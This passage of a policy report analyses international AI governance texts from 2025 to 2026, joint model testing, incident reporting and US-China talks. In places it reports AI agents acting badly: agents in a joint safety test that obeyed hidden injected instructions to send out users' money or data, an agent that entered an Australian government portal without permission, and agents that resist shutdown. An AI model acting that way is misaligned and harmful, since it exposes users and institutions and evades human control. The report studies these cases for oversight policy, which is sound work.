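The next text put to the two powers was the one France prepared for its summit in February 2025. It shows how a draft can fail to win over two governments for different reasons. A draft leaked beforehand, and Transformer's *Leaked* quoted Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, who thought it contained "effectively nothing except for platitudes". Transformer also doubted that the Trump administration would sign a text about diversity, inclusivity and sustainability. France kept all three themes in the final version,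 which the Canadian Prime Minister's Office published as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). Its priorities include narrowing digital divides, avoiding market concentration and making AI sustainable.

China and India were among the 58 countries that signed the Paris summit declaration, by the count in The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not sign. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that AI would not bring a new industrial revolution if governments stopped developers from taking risks, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* (2025). A British spokesperson objected instead that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on the challenge that AI poses to national security,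 according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* (2025). France could have met the British objection by writing more about security and oversight, but that would have given the United States another reason to refuse.

The United States returned a year later. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits. The declaration's practical initiatives were voluntary.

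The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, so they are willing to sign a text about catastrophic danger from AI. They have been less willing to sign texts that propose a new institution or outside testing of frontier models.

### Three texts from the autumn of 2026

The Carolina Principles apply to emerging technologies in general and never mention AI by name. They cover a technology's path from the laboratory to the market. Ministers aim to fund basic research, set up supervised trials in which companies can test products under relaxed rules, and weigh the losses from delayed adoption when they consider regulation. The G20 (2026) ministers do discuss AI in the accompanying statement, mainly as a tool for public services, and acknowledge the group's 2019 AI principles. Neither text has a clause on reporting AI incidents or on keeping AI under human control.

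The G20's record shows the host's influence. When India held the presidency in 2023, the leaders' declaration covered human oversight, safety and accountability alongside a "pro-innovation" approach. The United States, which holds the presidency in 2026, moved innovation to the centre, a contrast that Iran's Mehr News (2026) also drew. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the resulting agreement "a historic moment of unity" in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). So far only ministers have agreed to it. Their leaders are due to consider formally adopting it in December at President Trump's golf club in Doral, Florida, according to Business Standard. Britain takes over the presidency in 2027 and will then write the first drafts.

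The ministers were united, but their governments did not necessarily trust each other. In the week of the meeting, an account affiliated with Chinese state television accused the United States of using safety limits to assert control over AI, and Lutnick said he saw no reason to ease restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Both governments still supported the principles, which did not require either to change any of the policies that the other resented.

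In the September call, the President of the Republic of Finland and the other signatories ask companies for safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give independent evaluators enough access. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and they ask UN members to explore the new international institution. The word "mandatory" is ambiguous because the signatories address that request to companies and do not promise to pass laws requiring the testing.

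The 22 signatures came from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Ursula von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, but only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed in their own names. Mesazhi reported that the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Britain and France were missing at the launch. That week Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to set up a "globalist" system for controlling AI, according to Le Journal de Joliette's *Le Canada travaille avec des partenaires sur la sécurité de l'IA* (2026).

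France's president, Emmanuel Macron, then gathered about 50 participants in Paris and online on 9 November. The resulting Paris Call is unusual because companies signed it alongside governments. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), four civil society organisations and ten companies, although Libnanews (2026) reported that only seven companies took part in the meeting. The ten include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, France's Mistral AI and Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Google and Meta did not sign, as BetaKit noted in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026).

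The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models, especially for misuse and loss of control. They also promise to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in a shared public archive. Developers will disclose known risks, give qualified outside experts access and set up ways to interrupt their systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad de la IA* (2026). Governments will open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

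| | Carolina Principles, 2 September | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agreed | G20 ministers, including those of the US and China | 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 governments, 10 companies, 4 civil society organisations |
| New institutions | No clause for or against; voluntary international cooperation | UN members to explore an institution for standards and verification | Signatories to study a mechanism for international cooperation |
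| Testing | Supervised trials, partly to bring products to market sooner | "Mandatory" tests before release and independent evaluation | Common evaluation framework, outside experts, publication of non-sensitive results |
| Incident reports | None | Shared reporting of serious safety incidents | Early warnings and notification of serious incidents |
| Human control | None | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" | Ways to interrupt systems; loss of control among the risks to evaluate |

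The Paris Call has the most detailed promises about frontier AI and the fewest government signatories, with six. Five of them had already signed the September call, so France was the only new one. Fifteen of the twenty countries that signed in September, including Germany and Singapore, were not on the Paris Call's November list. Some may not have been invited, and the text remains open for signature.

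Macron wrote after the meeting that there was "a shared understanding of the situation" and that he had secured commitments from everyone, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). This is hard to accept in full, because ABC Color reported that Britain, Japan, Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary took part, and none of them is on the Canadian government's list. Global News's *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* (2026) did count Japan among the initial supporters. But Libnanews reported that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models. Participants may well have agreed that frontier AI is risky while disagreeing about what to do. That falls short of the common understanding that would let rivals slow down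 together.

### Do the two September texts conflict?

The published Carolina Principles contain no clause about new regulatory bodies, although Business Standard reported that they advise against creating new AI regulators. Such advice would conflict with the call that followed 19 days later. American officials were expected to oppose new regulators at the meeting, according to Outlook Business' *The US has urged G20 nations to avoid introducing new AI regulations* (2026), so Business Standard's report may reflect what the host wanted rather than what the ministers accepted.

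At least four G20 countries endorsed both texts: Australia, Canada, Germany and Türkiye. The EU also belongs to the G20, and von der Leyen signed the call. South Africa's president signed the call too, but the country may not have endorsed the principles, because Trump had said he would not invite it to the G20 in 2026. Lutnick announced that all G20 nations had endorsed them, but the ministers describe themselves only as those "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and do not list who was there.

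Read literally, the texts are compatible. The Carolina Principles mostly concern how a country regulates at home. Ministers call on members to "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, but they also allow for "engagement in international discussions", which includes exploring an institution. They accept new rules where existing law leaves a gap, so the principles leave room for a national AI regulator. A government could argue that an agent that resists being switched off creates such a gap, because the regulators of hospitals and banks were never set up to deal with it.

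Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, represented the EU at the meeting. She told Business Standard that the EU was eager to promote innovation and that recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. She seemed to consider the two goals compatible.

Canada is the only G20 country that endorsed all three autumn texts, and it has reasons to like each of them. Its government announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian AI company that signed the Paris Call, and has put $150 million into Bengio's work on safer AI. Carney had also discussed a "technological stability" council with other leaders. But when reporters asked whether Canada was leading the international effort, its AI minister, Evan Solomon, pointed to domestic legislation, including planned rules for chatbots. Canada can support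 growth, safety and an eventual institution at once because none of the texts has yet required it to choose among them.

Conflict would arise if governments tried to build the institution. It might, for example, require a 30-day test before any frontier model is released, and let inspectors ask a government to delay the release if the model fails. An American official could cite the Carolina Principles to object that this violates national sovereignty and ignores the drawbacks of delay. A Canadian official could cite the same document to reply that the test fills a gap in existing law. The conflict would be between policies that governments might pursue under the texts, and the wording would not resolve it. The United States would have fewer grounds to object to a more limited institution that only collected test results and reported them to its members.

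This loose tension could still become a contradiction if leaders at the December summit added a sentence against new AI regulators. If they adopt the ministers' text unchanged, Britain will easily reconcile it with the Manchester Compact it wants in 2027. Støre had said he hoped the G7 and the British G20 presidency would take up the September call, because he found both more focused than the UN.

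### Do shared principles have to come first?

One view is that governments should agree on principles before they design tests or institutions, because engineers need a shared aim to know what to test for. A government worried about biological weapons would test what a model knows, while one worried about loss of control would test whether the model obeys an order to stop. A clear statement of shared concern can also help each side expect restraint from the other.

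Another view is that governments can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this an incompletely theorized agreement in a 1995 article of that name. Judges on one court may agree that an employer treated a worker unlawfully even though one cares about equality, another about economic efficiency, and a third about precedent. If they had to agree on a moral theory first, they might never decide the case.

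In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) applied the idea to AI researchers rather than states. Some researchers focused on present harms such as biased decisions, others focused on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems, and the two groups often saw each other as competitors for attention. Stix and Maas proposed that they cooperate on policies both had reason to want, while keeping their different priorities. Independent audits are a good example, because an auditor with access to a model can check it for both discrimination and signs of deception.

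*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar case for countries, looking mainly at Europe and North America's relations with East Asia. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that people often underestimate how much of the mistrust between these regions comes from misunderstandings rather than fundamental disagreements. They add that countries do not need common standards in every area of AI, and can sometimes agree on practical questions even when they disagree about abstract values. They recommend translating important documents and exchanging researchers to reduce misunderstandings.

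Declarations on AI usually do the opposite. Governments agree on an abstract term, such as fairness, but disagree about what it requires in a particular case, as the EU and China did over facial recognition. Sunstein recognised this kind of agreement too, and thought it could be useful in writing constitutions. It postpones the dispute until someone has to apply the term. Courts can then settle the dispute under a constitution, but the AI declarations have no courts to do this.

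Incident warnings are probably the best place to try agreement on practice. The American government might want early warning of an escaped AI agent because the agent could steal military secrets, while the Chinese government might want it because the agent could disrupt public order. They would need to agree on what counts as an escape and how soon to warn each other, but not on which harm is worse or how likely AI is to one day escape human control altogether.

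But shared reasons become more important when a practice is expensive or needs revising. Suppose two governments both require a stopping test, one because it fears loss of control and the other because it fears hackers will misuse agents. If better security made misuse unlikely, the second government might drop the test just as the first wanted a harder one. The problem is worse for an agreement to slow down, because a state that held back for reasons other than fear of disaster might resume racing without warning.

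Governments can start sharing warnings and comparing test methods now, without settling much of their disagreement about AI's future. They are unlikely to accept long delays or intrusive inspections until they agree more on why these are needed. Practical cooperation may help them reach that agreement, because officials who regularly examine the same incidents will have more evidence in common.

### Do voluntary promises change what anyone does?

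None of the three autumn texts is legally binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the Paris Call's contents but that it "will never work" without regulators to follow it up. Research on earlier promises supports a somewhat less absolute conclusion.

The best data on whether AI commitments are kept come from promises that companies made to the Biden administration. Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies signed up to eight commitments, including outside testing of models and the protection of model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the commitments into specific criteria and scores each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average score was just over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored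 highest with 83%. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because Wang and colleagues could score only what was public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. But precautions that a government cannot see give it little reason to trust a rival's companies. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify.

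The scores also do not measure how much the promises changed what companies did. OpenAI might have tested its models just as carefully if it had never signed anything. To measure this, researchers would need to compare companies that signed with similar companies that did not, or find a practice that began soon after a promise and has no other likely cause. The best candidate may be the publication of safety thresholds, which companies promised in Seoul in 2024 and 12 of the 20 signatories had done by the end of 2025. Several of the 12 had no such policy before the promise, but some already did.

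At least one controlled experiment has tested whether ethical principles alone affect decisions in software. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 students and 105 professional developers difficult situations from software work. Some participants saw the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, and the rest did not. The code made no detectable difference to their answers. The experiment tested only a brief reading, so it is weak evidence about principles that a company trains its staff to follow or that journalists use to embarrass the company. But it is some evidence that writing down good principles is not enough to change how people act.

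By one measure, governments appear to keep their promises better than the AI companies do. The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto checks whether members act on a selection of their summit promises. It gives each member 1 for full compliance, 0 for partial and −1 for none, then converts the average to a percentage. The result has been around 70% over the years. But many G20 promises cover things that members were going to do anyway, and a promise to "promote" research is easy to keep. The UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics called for more work, and most of the countries that adopted it had not taken up the agency's tools.

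These results suggest that a voluntary promise works best when it is specific, fairly easy to keep, and outsiders can see whether it has been kept. The Carolina Principles are vague almost throughout, since no one could show that a minister had failed to "aim to" do something. The September call is mostly a list of requests to others. The Paris Call is more specific, but it has two important gaps.

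One gap is that its signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised. Companies may already have a duty to follow such standards where they exist, and in countries without them the promise has no content until the authorities act. Much therefore depends on the United States, which is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but did not sign. The other gap is that the French announcement, as Libnanews noted, gave neither a timetable nor sanctions, so a developer that has published nothing in two years can still claim to be working on it.

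The signatories could close the second gap without a treaty by agreeing that each developer will publish its first evaluation in the shared archive by a fixed date and name the outside experts who took part. They could also list and briefly describe everything a developer withheld as sensitive. A researcher could then count how many of the ten companies met the deadline and compare them with Google and Meta, which made no commitments.

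## How countries test models together and warn each other of incidents

The signatories of the Paris Call promised to develop a common way of evaluating frontier models, but an evaluation is only a check if someone has to act on the result. To turn a principle such as human control into such a check, governments have to name a danger, choose a measurable ability that would bring it about, set a threshold, run the test, and agree on what happens to a model above the threshold.

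Suppose governments worry about AI systems attacking essential services. They might test whether an agent can break into a copy of a well-defended company network without human help. To use invented numbers, they could set the threshold at a 25% success rate, have an institute give the agent 20 attempts, and require the developer to delay any model that succeeds at least five times. An agent whose true success rate is exactly 25% would succeed fewer than five times in about 41% of such tests. Two institutes testing it separately would therefore reach opposite verdicts almost half the time, even if neither made a mistake or acted in bad faith. An institute that gave the agent better tools or more time would also record a higher score, so governments would need to agree on those as well as on the threshold, the number of attempts and the rule for delaying a model.

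### What became of the Seoul thresholds

At the AI summit in Seoul on 22 May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU planned to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) named two dangers, that a model might help people outside government make or use chemical or biological weapons, and that it might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

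The ministers set themselves the "ambition" of developing proposals before the Paris summit in February 2025. Almost a year later, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds. The work since Seoul that *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes came from companies, which published their own safety frameworks, and from campaigners who want governments to draw red lines.

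Company thresholds are a poor substitute for shared ones because each company measures something different. Jackson and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds in these frameworks as of 2025. Amazon's critical threshold was whether someone with roughly an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking could use the model to find valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them. The start-up Magic asked, among other things, whether the model made it at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert to find such flaws. A model that greatly helped experts but was too difficult for anyone else to use might cross Magic's threshold but not Amazon's. Meta defined its thresholds by outcomes, such as a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company, and xAI had no cyber threshold yet. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that, as of late 2025, none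 of the three Chinese companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a framework had done so.

Governments probably failed partly because no permanent body was responsible for the work between summits, and France, the next host, had other priorities. They also had a reason to avoid precision, because a minister who agrees to a numerical threshold has to act when a domestic company reaches it, and in 2024 hardly any government had the legal power to stop a release.

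### A network of government testers

Governments have made more progress on testing. In 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed in Seoul that their publicly funded institutes would cooperate, and the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) launched in San Francisco that November. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China is not a member, so the network includes only one of the two countries that build most frontier models.

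In December 2025 the members changed the network's name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explained the change as a new focus on the science of measurement. Britain and the United States had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network, since measuring what a model can do does not commit anyone to calling it dangerous. But the change moved the network further from deciding what level of ability is unacceptable.

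The members agree on many points of method. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several. Evaluators should state a test's purpose before running it, describe the test well enough for others to repeat it, and estimate the uncertainty in its results. At the time, the members had not agreed on whether every test should start from a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or on how much evaluators should publish. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers matters such as choosing benchmarks, keeping logs, and getting a model to perform as well as it can. Such guidance lets a Japanese minister compare a British result with a Korean one, but the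 minister still has to decide alone what result would be too dangerous.

### What the joint tests found

The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot in 2024. The second, described in the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. In the third, published in July 2025, nine of the ten members tested AI agents. The United States did not take part, and the Australian government does not name it as a participant in the second test either.

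Singapore led the part of the third test that dealt with fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports how two unnamed models, acting as agents, handled 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. In others the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger. The rest were innocent requests with a trap, such as a request to post a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents' actions had no real consequences. Singapore's institute ran the agents, and people from the participating institutes marked each attempt as a pass or a fail. Two other models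 also marked the attempts, to test whether AI could do the human markers' job.

The larger agent passed between 33% and 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one between 14% and 35%. The best scores on any group of tasks were 60% to 70%, compared with about 99% in the second test, in which models only held conversations. The two tests used different models and tasks, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model that gives safe answers in conversation may still act unsafely when it has tools. The agents' average pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only the larger agent did better in English.

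Language made more difference to the marking. The better AI judge disagreed with the human markers on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI judges were usually too lenient. When a user asked an agent to move money out of stolen accounts, for example, they classed the request as innocent. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter than the human markers. If governments relied on AI judges, the same pass mark could therefore mean different things in different languages.

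The test set-up also affected the results for reasons that had little to do with safety. An agent could fail an innocent task containing a trap simply because it could not use the tools. Agents failed to complete about 30% of the innocent tasks in English, partly because some simulated tools did not behave like real ones. For example, the simulated search tool for GitHub, a code-sharing site, did not accept common commands that work on the real site. Some agents copied a hidden instruction as ordinary text instead of treating it as an order, so a more realistic trap might have caught them. In the English tests alone, agents showed in at least seven attempts that they knew the situation was artificial. One invented a false identity as asked, while explaining that people should use such simulations responsibly.

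If governments had set a pass mark of 50%, the larger agent would have passed in some languages and failed in others. But Seah and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, and with 156 tasks even the best result, 57%, has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. They treated the exercise as a trial of the method rather than of the models, and it is more convincing as a trial of the method. It showed the institutes which details they would have to standardise before anyone could fairly use such a test to delay a release.

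Not every member had the same say in the design. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published record of all three tests and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on phishing and impersonation for the third test and marked the answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model itself. Adan and colleagues argue that taking part in this way does not enable a country to repeat a test or to decide for itself what counts as harm. They add that money cannot be the whole explanation, since Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either, and that either country may have chosen its role. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the test. That would make a joint test slower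 to organise, but a government is more likely to believe an unwelcome result if it has run a test itself.

The institutes have continued testing in smaller groups. In the third joint test, the Singaporean and Korean institutes noticed that agents mishandled sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them, so they designed a follow-up. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes this second study, which used 12 routine office and web tasks, such as helping a new employee get started. This is a modest benefit of the network, since a joint test gave two members a specific problem to study together in more detail.

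### Reporting incidents

Tests before release will miss some problems, so governments also need to hear about what goes wrong afterwards. Both the September call for human control and the Paris Call ask for reports of serious incidents but leave most of the details open. A workable rule has to specify what triggers a report, who receives it, when it is due, and what the sender may leave out.

Some rules for reporting AI incidents already exist, but they are national or regional. Under California's frontier AI law of 2025, developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, companies that follow the code of practice for general-purpose AI report them to the European Commission's AI Office. The nearest international precedent is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster.

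| | California law | EU code of practice | Nuclear convention of 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | Listed events, such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | Serious incidents, including deaths, disrupted infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | A release of radioactive material that could matter for safety in another country |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Developers of the most capable models | The government with jurisdiction over the facility |
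| Who receives it | The state's emergency office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Countries that may be affected, and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
| How soon | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 2 to 15 days after the company becomes aware, depending on the harm | "Forthwith" |
| What stays private | Reports are exempt from the state's public records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets and security information | A government may mark information as confidential; reporting weapons accidents is voluntary |

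What triggers an incident report matters most. Governments will learn of a dangerous pattern late if developers report only deaths and injuries, but officials will receive thousands of reports and may overlook the important ones if developers report every odd thing an agent does. For agents, a sensible trigger would be any entry into a system without permission, even if it did no damage, because the next agent to do so might be more capable.

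Senders also need to be able to withhold some details, because a full report on how an agent broke into a hospital's network would show others how to do the same. In the first message, they can leave out the method and still report when the incident happened, whose systems it affected, whether it is still going on and what the recipient should do. They can share the technical details privately once the victim has fixed the weakness.

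### The Australian case

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days after the entry.

A notification rule would have shortened only part of that delay, because the deadline normally starts when the company finds out. OpenAI found out in August, 44 to 74 days after the incident, and the government heard 10 to 40 days after OpenAI did. If OpenAI had had to tell Australia within three days of finding out, the government would have heard 7 to 37 days sooner. A 15-day deadline like California's would have shortened the delay by at most 25 days, and possibly not at all.

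Governments would have to regulate detection to shorten the longer part of the delay. They could require developers to record every outside system their agents contact and check those records weekly for unauthorised entry. If OpenAI had found the incident within a week and reported it within three days, Australia would have known by 28 June. Operators of public websites could also catch more intrusions if agents had to identify themselves when they connect, though an agent that ignores its instructions might also fail to identify itself.

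Even a short deadline does little for Australia if the report goes to someone else. California's emergency office has no duty to pass reports on to the Australian government, and entering a foreign government's portal is not by itself a reportable incident under the state's rules. The case might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code, but OpenAI would have reported it to the EU. Australia and the United States both belong to the network of institutes, whose members exchange testing methods but have no duty to warn each other. An international rule could require developers to notify the affected country directly and send a copy to their own government.

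### How far the nuclear convention is a model

The reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the explosion, and it came into force a month later. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all signed it despite the Cold War.

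The convention requires governments to give the warning, even when the accident is at a privately owned plant. If OpenAI had told the United States government about its agent, a similar AI convention would have obliged the government to warn Australia immediately. The governments that joined also had to name a contact point that other countries could reach at any hour. Few have done this for AI, although it would cost little. The convention doesn't specify how many hours a government has to give warning, and it sets no penalties, so compliance depends largely on a government's fear of embarrassment.

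That fear is stronger when neighbours can find out for themselves. Radiation drifts across borders and sets off instruments in other countries, as it did in Sweden. An AI agent's intrusion may leave no obvious trace, and a victim who finds one may not be able to tell whether it came from a runaway agent, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. Governments therefore need warnings from each other about AI incidents even more than about nuclear ones, but the lack of clear evidence will also make it easier for a government to stay silent about an incident.

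The exception for weapons would cause more trouble with AI. The five established nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report weapons accidents, which are at least recognisable. A military or intelligence agency is unlikely to report that one of its hacking agents has done something unintended, since it would have to admit what the agent was doing. Yet this is the kind of incident that another country is most likely to mistake for an attack.

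### The United States and China

The US and Chinese governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California. Analysts counted a "meeting of minds on AI" among the noteworthy results, according to the South China Morning Post's *Xi-Biden summit hit pause on troubled US-China relations*. Officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about restrictions on their access to technology. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

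When Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they agreed on the principle that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting. The promise was easy to make in one respect, because neither military wanted to hand that decision to a machine. It also left out systems that might advise a leader, such as one that wrongly reports incoming missiles. The promise is still valuable because each government knows that the other has publicly accepted it, though neither can inspect the other's command system to verify it.

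High-level talks resumed in September 2026, a few days before Xi visited Washington. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the Americans had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He wanted the two leading AI powers to move "from opaque to more transparency", according to The Tribune's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*. After the summit, the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, due to meet again by November, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Americans call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China announced the same two steps but kept the term AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

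But Trump also said that America led China by at least a year and would not slow down. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he added, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That stance is largely compatible with a safety channel, because a government can warn a rival that a system has escaped without telling it how the system works.

By mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent had said they would use the coming meeting in Shenzhen to work out how to send warnings and to share ways of testing advanced systems. Two days before the meeting, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November,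 but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, at a difficult moment. On 15 November the United States and nine partners, including Britain and Japan, had announced a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, and a Chinese spokesperson objected to closed groupings. The next day, the US Commerce Department again tightened China's access to advanced chips.

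Trump and Xi's main result on AI was a verbal understanding about weapons. Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement as covering major military operations. These are different rules, because a general could approve an operation in which a thousand drones choose their own targets without anyone being involved in each decision to fire. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader statement by Xi, that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

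The military agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Although it covers far more than the Lima promise, it is weaker because neither side has published wording that the other could hold it to. Neither government has explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). In these reports, neither Bessent nor Xinhua gave a date for the incident channel to start. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, and the two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

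Officials could start the channel without settling any of the larger disputes. They would need to name contact points staffed day and night, agree on a short list of events that would trigger a warning and a standard form for the first message, and practise using the channel. Practice matters because governments do not always answer calls in a crisis. After American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

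### Would rivals hide incidents and copy tests?

Sceptics expect each side to hide the incidents that matter most. A government that reports one admits that its developers lost control of a system and may also reveal what that system can do. Companies have similar reasons to hide incidents from their own governments, which then cannot report them. If a government reported no incidents, nobody could verify that none had happened.

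This objection is strong for incidents that stay inside a laboratory. If a Chinese company stops an agent before it leaves the company's computers, the American government will probably never hear of it. That is a loss, because such near misses would do the most to convince both governments that racing is dangerous, and restraint in the two-state game depends on that belief.

The objection is weaker for incidents that reach the other country, because the victim may discover them anyway. Suppose an American company's AI agent gets into the control system of a Chinese power grid. If the US government says nothing and Chinese engineers find the intruder, they may take it for the start of an attack and advise their leaders to respond. It is already hard to tell who is behind an attack that uses AI. Jackson and colleagues recount that in 2025 Anthropic found a Chinese state-sponsored group had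 used Anthropic's American-made AI for 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. A victim who could identify only the model might have blamed the United States.

Even governments that otherwise distrust each other gain from avoiding a conflict that neither intended. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this in 1971. Though they were still aiming thousands of warheads at each other, they promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon.

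A warning is only useful if the recipient believes it. A government that had deliberately attacked another country's power grid could falsely claim that an AI agent had escaped. The sender would need to include information that the victim can check and an attacker would want to keep secret, such as a list of every machine the agent entered and a way to shut it out. A warning is also more believable if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything wrong.

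Sharing tests is also risky because a test of hacking ability contains working examples of attacks, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. According to AISI's summary, the Canadian institute says evaluators should openly state a test's purpose and method but withhold dangerous datasets and ways around a model's safeguards. The American and Chinese governments could follow the same rule and each write their own secret tasks to a common design.

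Their results would then be harder to compare, because small differences in tasks and tools change the scores, as the network's third test showed. To reduce this problem, each government could run its secret test on the same older model, whose weights anyone can download, and they could exchange the scores. If the model passed 40% of the American tasks and 70% of the Chinese ones, both governments would know that the Chinese test was easier, at least for that model, without either revealing anything about its newest systems.

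## What climate treaties show about moving from principles to commitments

Governments can learn about a danger from shared tests and incident warnings and still be free to do nothing about it. Making commitments to each other would limit that freedom. They have tried this in three ways for climate change since 1992, with modest results, and in a fourth way for the ozone layer, which worked much better.

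### Three designs for a climate treaty

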